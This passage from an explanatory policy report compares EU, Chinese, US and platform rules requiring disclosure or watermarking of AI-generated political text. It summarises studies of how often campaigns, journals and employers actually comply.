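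The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt spelling and grammar corrections, light polishing and translation from marking. Summaries must be marked, as must rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. A foreign campaign can therefore use a chatbot to translate its posts without anyone having to mark the text. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law, which the EU's Court of Justice could reject.

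Open-source systems are not exempt from the marking requirement, but a company that publishes only a model does not have to mark anything. Whoever builds a system from that model and puts it into service becomes the provider, so an influence operator who does this at home is required to watermark the operation's own propaganda.

The details are in a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), companies that follow the code must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most social media posts are shorter than that. The companies' detection tools must generally be free, with unlimited use for regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. By 2 February 2027, the companies must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example by running a shared one.

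The European Commission goes further and expects providers to make detection available to anyone who may come across the text. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their text detectors mainly to approved organisations, so they don't seem to meet that standard yet. They could reply that the law requires only what is technically feasible, and that a detector open to everyone would also help people remove the watermark.

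### The EU's rule for publishers

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act applies to deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system professionally. If they publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must disclose that a model generated or altered it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation didn't postpone it. It also covers text generated before that date but published afterwards.

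The European Commission interprets "public interest" broadly to include politics, public administration, justice, health, the environment and any economic or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. Opinions count as informing the public, as facts do. Readers must be able to see the notice when they first meet the text, so a line in the terms of use is not enough.

Text counts as "published" only if it is open to a fairly large and indefinite number of readers, which excludes closed chat groups and private correspondence. A thousand differently worded letters, each sent privately to the same legislator, would probably need no label.

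The biggest gap is the exception for edited text. A publisher needs no label if a person has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission sets a fairly high standard for the review, requiring someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or having another AI system do the editing doesn't count, and a substantial AI change after the editor approves the text cancels the exception. The public should be able to easily find the name or function of whoever is responsible, with contact details.

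A newspaper with editorial oversight can therefore publish a column written entirely by a model without having to tell its readers. The reasoning is that someone is accountable for the column. That accountability protects readers against invented facts, but not against a misleading byline.

The exception is also hard to police. Under the code of practice, deployers must name the responsible person and document how they organise reviews, but Freshfields notes that they need not record the review of each text. An inspector who suspects that nobody read a particular article may find a description of the review procedure but no record that anyone followed it for that article.

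Fines for breaking either rule can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. National authorities enforce the rules for publishers, and anyone may complain to them.

### China

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025 and reach further than the EU's rules. Chatbots and writing services must put a visible notice in the text they generate and a hidden label in the file's metadata. People who post AI content on a platform must declare it, and there is no exception for text that a person has reviewed. A user can ask for text without the visible notice, but the service must then keep a record for at least six months and explain the user's own duty to label.

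Platforms must also check files for the hidden label and tell readers when they find one. If there is no label but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. This last step matters most for text, because the label is stored in the file's metadata and is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a post. The platform then relies on the poster's honesty or on detectors, which are unreliable for short posts.

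### The United States

No federal law requires a notice on AI text in politics. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, comes closest among the states. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote, unless the operator discloses the bot. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, made without a person, so it does not cover someone who pastes a chatbot's words into an account by hand.

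California's AI Transparency Act looks more like the EU's marking rule, but it covers only images, video and audio, so a system that generates only text has no duties under it. The legislature postponed the Act's start from January to August 2026.

Gueorguieva and colleagues list 26 states that passed laws on AI content in elections between 2019 and 2025. Texas and Minnesota prohibit certain content, and the other 24 require disclosure. Mississippi allows up to five years in prison, New Mexico fines offenders up to $1,000 per violation, and they list no penalty for three states. Many of the laws apply only for 30 to 120 days before an election.

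Nearly all of these state laws target "materially deceptive" content. Oregon's test, for instance, is whether a reasonable person would get a materially different impression from the altered image or recording than from the original. A policy page that a chatbot wrote for a candidate has no original to compare it with. Wisconsin's law isn't limited to deceptive content, but it applies only to audio and video. The federal bill that Congresswoman Shontel Brown proposed in October 2026 would likewise require labels only on simulated or altered video and audio of candidates.

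Courts have limited these laws further. Christopher Kohls, who made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, sued over AB 2839, California's law on deceptive election content. A federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024, two weeks after the governor signed it, and overturned it in August 2025 for violating freedom of speech. The same judge struck down a companion law requiring large platforms to remove or label such content, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

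A law requiring labels on ordinary political text would probably face stronger objections, because it would apply to honest statements as well as deceptive ones. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A state could argue that naming a tool reveals less than naming an author, but it would still force speakers to add words to their political speech.

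### What the platforms require

Platforms' disclosure rules also focus on images and sound. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that Meta requires election advertisers to disclose AI-altered content and keeps the ads in a public library, and that Instagram automatically labels images made with certain AI tools. YouTube and TikTok ask users to disclose realistic AI-made video or audio. When YouTube introduced its rule in 2024, it expressly exempted AI-written scripts.

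Platforms act against fake identities, whether a person or an AI writes the posts. Meta removed the accounts linked to IntelEye for using fake identities, not for posting unlabelled AI text. Rules about AI text mostly come from smaller communities such as r/ChangeMyView, whose ban didn't stop the Zurich experiment.

### Four cases

The table shows how these rules apply to undisclosed AI text about politics. It leaves out the US state election laws because almost none of them cover ordinary text.

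| Case | EU rule for publishers | China's measures, if posted there | California's bot law | Large platforms' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert foreign persona | Breaks the rule if aimed at EU readers | Must declare | Applies only if the account is automated and tries to sway a vote by deception | Banned as a fake identity |
| Newspaper columnist | No label needed after real editorial review | Must declare | Doesn't apply | No rule on text |
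| Candidate's website | Label needed unless someone reviews the text and takes responsibility | Must declare | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Anonymous private poster | Exempt | Must declare | Applies only to automated accounts, as above | No general rule, though some communities ban AI text |

The EU's rule is strictest on invented personas. The European Commission counts a foreign operator as a deployer if the operator foresees that people in the EU will see the text. An operator posting as an invented persona can't use the exception for edited text, because the person responsible for the text has to be real and reachable. If AI agents run the account, Article 50(1) also requires their provider to design them to disclose that they are AI. The Commission also says an agent should disclose whom it is acting for, and it lists AI bots on social networks among the systems covered.

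These disclosure rules are hard to enforce against someone in St Petersburg, but more useful against commercial operators inside the EU. The French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites had a company behind it, and under today's rules a regulator could fine that company without having to show that any article was false.

The Commission gives no example involving a candidate. But running for office is hardly a "purely personal" activity, so a campaign in the EU would normally count as a deployer. It could avoid labeling its AI text by having a knowledgeable person check each page and by naming who is responsible for the site. An American candidate who addresses only American voters has no duty under EU law.

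Under the EU's rules, private posters don't have to disclose AI text, even if they have a million readers, as long as they don't post professionally. Someone who regularly earns money from posting loses the exemption. But nobody can tell from an anonymous account whether its owner is a hobbyist, a sponsored influencer or a foreign employee, so readers can't apply the EU's most important distinction to these accounts. The model maker must still mark the text. If the poster used a watermarking service and generated more than about 150 words, the text should contain a watermark.

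### Thirteen thousand American candidates

The best evidence on political AI use under disclosure laws comes from a study of American campaigns by Gueorguieva and colleagues. They listed 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025 and collected what they could from campaign websites, X accounts and an archive of campaign emails. They could measure AI use for 7,144 of the candidates. Pangram flagged AI use in 7.6% of the 29,996 text samples, with the lowest share in emails (3.7%). GPT-5.4-mini flagged it in 6.1% of 104,562 images.

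The team gave each campaign an AI score from 0 to 1, which combines how much of its text looked AI-written with the share of its images that the image model flagged. Scores in races for state legislatures and the US House rose significantly from 2024 to 2025. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than their challengers. This may be because incumbents had more staff, although differences in campaign funding didn't seem to explain the gap.

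The researchers searched the website texts for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "LLM", read the matches, and found only one site with a disclosure notice. The notice did not specify which content it covered. Pangram, an AI-text detector, had flagged about 900 of the 12,206 website samples. The published list of search terms contains no chatbot names, so the search could have missed notices that mentioned only ChatGPT, but it probably did not miss many.

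Two of the researchers also checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure from either the candidate or the platform. This result is weaker than it looks, because many of the flagged images could be real photographs, which need no disclosure. In a test on 340 images, half of them AI-generated according to an earlier study, the image model wrongly flagged about 18 of the other 170, or one in ten, and it flagged only 6% of the candidates' images. The text result doesn't have this problem, because Pangram wrongly flags text far less often.

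Spending reports were no better as a form of disclosure. The team found 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, mostly to contact voters or handle logistics, but its detectors found no AI content from about half of them. Candidates who use free chatbots have no spending to report.

### Did the state laws change anything?

Gueorguieva and colleagues compared how average AI scores changed in states with and without a law, rather than the scores themselves. The states differ in many other ways, and legislators may have acted where campaigns were already using a lot of AI. If the average score rises from 0.05 to 0.06 in one state after it passes a law, and from 0.05 to 0.08 over the same years in a state without one, the law's estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 0.01 − 0.03, or −0.02.

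Their statistical model does this for all the states at once. It gives each state its own baseline and each election year its own level, and adjusts for party, incumbency, funding, special elections and how the district leans. After these adjustments, it compares candidates who ran after their state's law took effect with those who did not.

| Candidates | Estimated difference under a law | 95% margin of error |
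|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

The figures are in transformed units, not percentage points. For all candidates together, the difference is indistinguishable from zero. Federal candidates under a law used modestly less AI, but the estimates for federal and state candidates are so close that the laws may well have had the same effect on both groups, or no effect on either.

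The federal result also rests on little data. Of the 956 federal candidates on the researchers' list, 938 ran in 2024, when a state's law covered either all of its candidates or none. A comparison of the same state with and without a law can therefore draw on at most the 18 who ran in special elections in 2023 and 2025. A second kind of model, which relies less on changes within a state, gave the opposite result, with candidates scoring about 6% higher under disclosure laws and 15% higher under prohibitions. The researchers caution that none of these differences shows that a law changed anyone's behaviour.

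The researchers date California's law from 1 January 2024, their default when they can't find the exact date, and treat the state's candidates in November 2024 as regulated. But a judge had already blocked most of the law by then.

Even with perfect data, the comparison couldn't show the effect of requiring disclosure of ordinary AI text. The state laws deal with deceptive media, so a candidate can publish an honest page about school funding drafted by a chatbot and still comply with all of them. The study also measures how much AI content campaigns produced, not how much of it they labelled, so its estimate would be zero for a law that got every candidate to label AI content but didn't reduce their use of it.

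The EU's disclosure rule covers text, so researchers can now test whether such a duty increases disclosure. They could run a detector on political web pages published before and after the rule began in August 2026, and count the notices on the flagged pages. They would still have to find out which pages without a notice were exempt because they had gone through a proper review.

### Compliance where a duty covers text

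*Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, by He and Bu, covers 5,114 journals. About 70% had a policy on AI, usually one that required authors to disclose its use. AI writing grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. A full-text search of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 found 76 that disclosed AI use, or about one in a thousand.

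Not all 75,000 papers involved AI, and some policies exempt language editing. But if only a tenth contained AI text that should have been disclosed, 76 disclosures would mean that about 1% of those papers complied. Anonymous political posters have less reason to comply than these authors, who sign their names, depend on their reputations and have usually ticked a box about the journal's rules.

Parliaments are advised, but not required, to disclose AI use. Suvanto and colleagues note that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents with the tool's name and version, and that British government guidance asks officials to signpost AI content where possible. They add that politicians rarely disclose their use of AI tools.

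A New York City law on automated hiring tools shows why missing notices are hard to interpret. Since 2023 it has required employers that use such tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. Student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite the study as a sign of how poorly such mandates work. But employers decide for themselves whether their tool falls under the law, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing notice is a violation or a legitimate exemption. The EU's exception for edited text creates the same difficulty, since an unlabeled political article might be human-written, AI-written and properly reviewed, or AI-written and illegally unlabeled.

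Official enforcement has added little so far. Gueorguieva and colleagues point to a lack of litigation under the state election laws, so it is still unclear exactly which uses those laws cover. They also cite research showing that election boards often lack the technical capacity to monitor AI. In the EU, the publishers' duty has applied for four months and the marking duty for older systems for three days.

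### Do the rules bind only the honest?

Most honest writers ignore AI disclosure rules, as critics expect deceptive ones to. Scientists, candidates and newspaper columnists rarely disclose AI use, whether or not a rule requires it. They have a reason not to, since readers trust people less when they admit to using AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment in which voters found candidates less authentic and less trustworthy after seeing an AI disclosure. An unenforced rule therefore mainly hurts the few people who follow it.

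Defenders of the EU's approach can answer that, besides requiring publishers to label AI text, it requires a small number of companies to mark the text before it reaches publishers. A company with annual revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion for failing to comply. According to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, the organisations that signed the code of practice's section for model makers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The named signatories of the publishers' section include Lufthansa, Lenovo and the jeweller Bulgari, none of them known for political commentary.

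A watermark also doesn't depend on the writer's honesty. Iranian and Russian operators used ChatGPT and Claude to write articles, pitches and comments, and a watermark would have gone into the longer pieces whether or not they wanted it. This is the strongest argument for the rules. They have already changed what companies do, since several began marking text only as the deadline approached.

Marking does not cover all AI text. Operators can avoid it by using open-weight models, as the Iranian and Chinese agent campaigns did, or by rewriting the text. Under OpenAI's plan, ChatGPT would by default give operators outside the EU unmarked text, even for articles aimed at French or German readers. The code's 200-token minimum also excludes the short comments used to create the appearance of a majority. In the American campaign study, X posts averaged only 125 tokens even after the researchers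 discarded those under 70.

That last gap may be smaller in practice. Watermarking that works word by word can also leave its pattern in short texts, unless the company switches it off for them. One comment wouldn't prove anything, but a platform could test a few hundred comments from the same account together.

The AI Act does not require platforms to run that test. The European Commission counts a platform that only carries other people's text as neither provider nor deployer, and "strongly" encourages it to preserve marks and help users detect AI content. The largest platforms have a separate duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and the Commission suggests that the marks could help them do so. China is the only one of the three jurisdictions that requires platforms to look for AI text and flag it. If a democracy imposed a similar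 duty, platforms facing fines would tend to flag too much, including some text written by people.

A single detector for all companies would also make it easier to check posts for watermarks. Massin writes that Google has been working with OpenAI, Apple, Nvidia and others on its SynthID watermark, which may make a shared detector easier to build. The signatories have until 2 February 2027.
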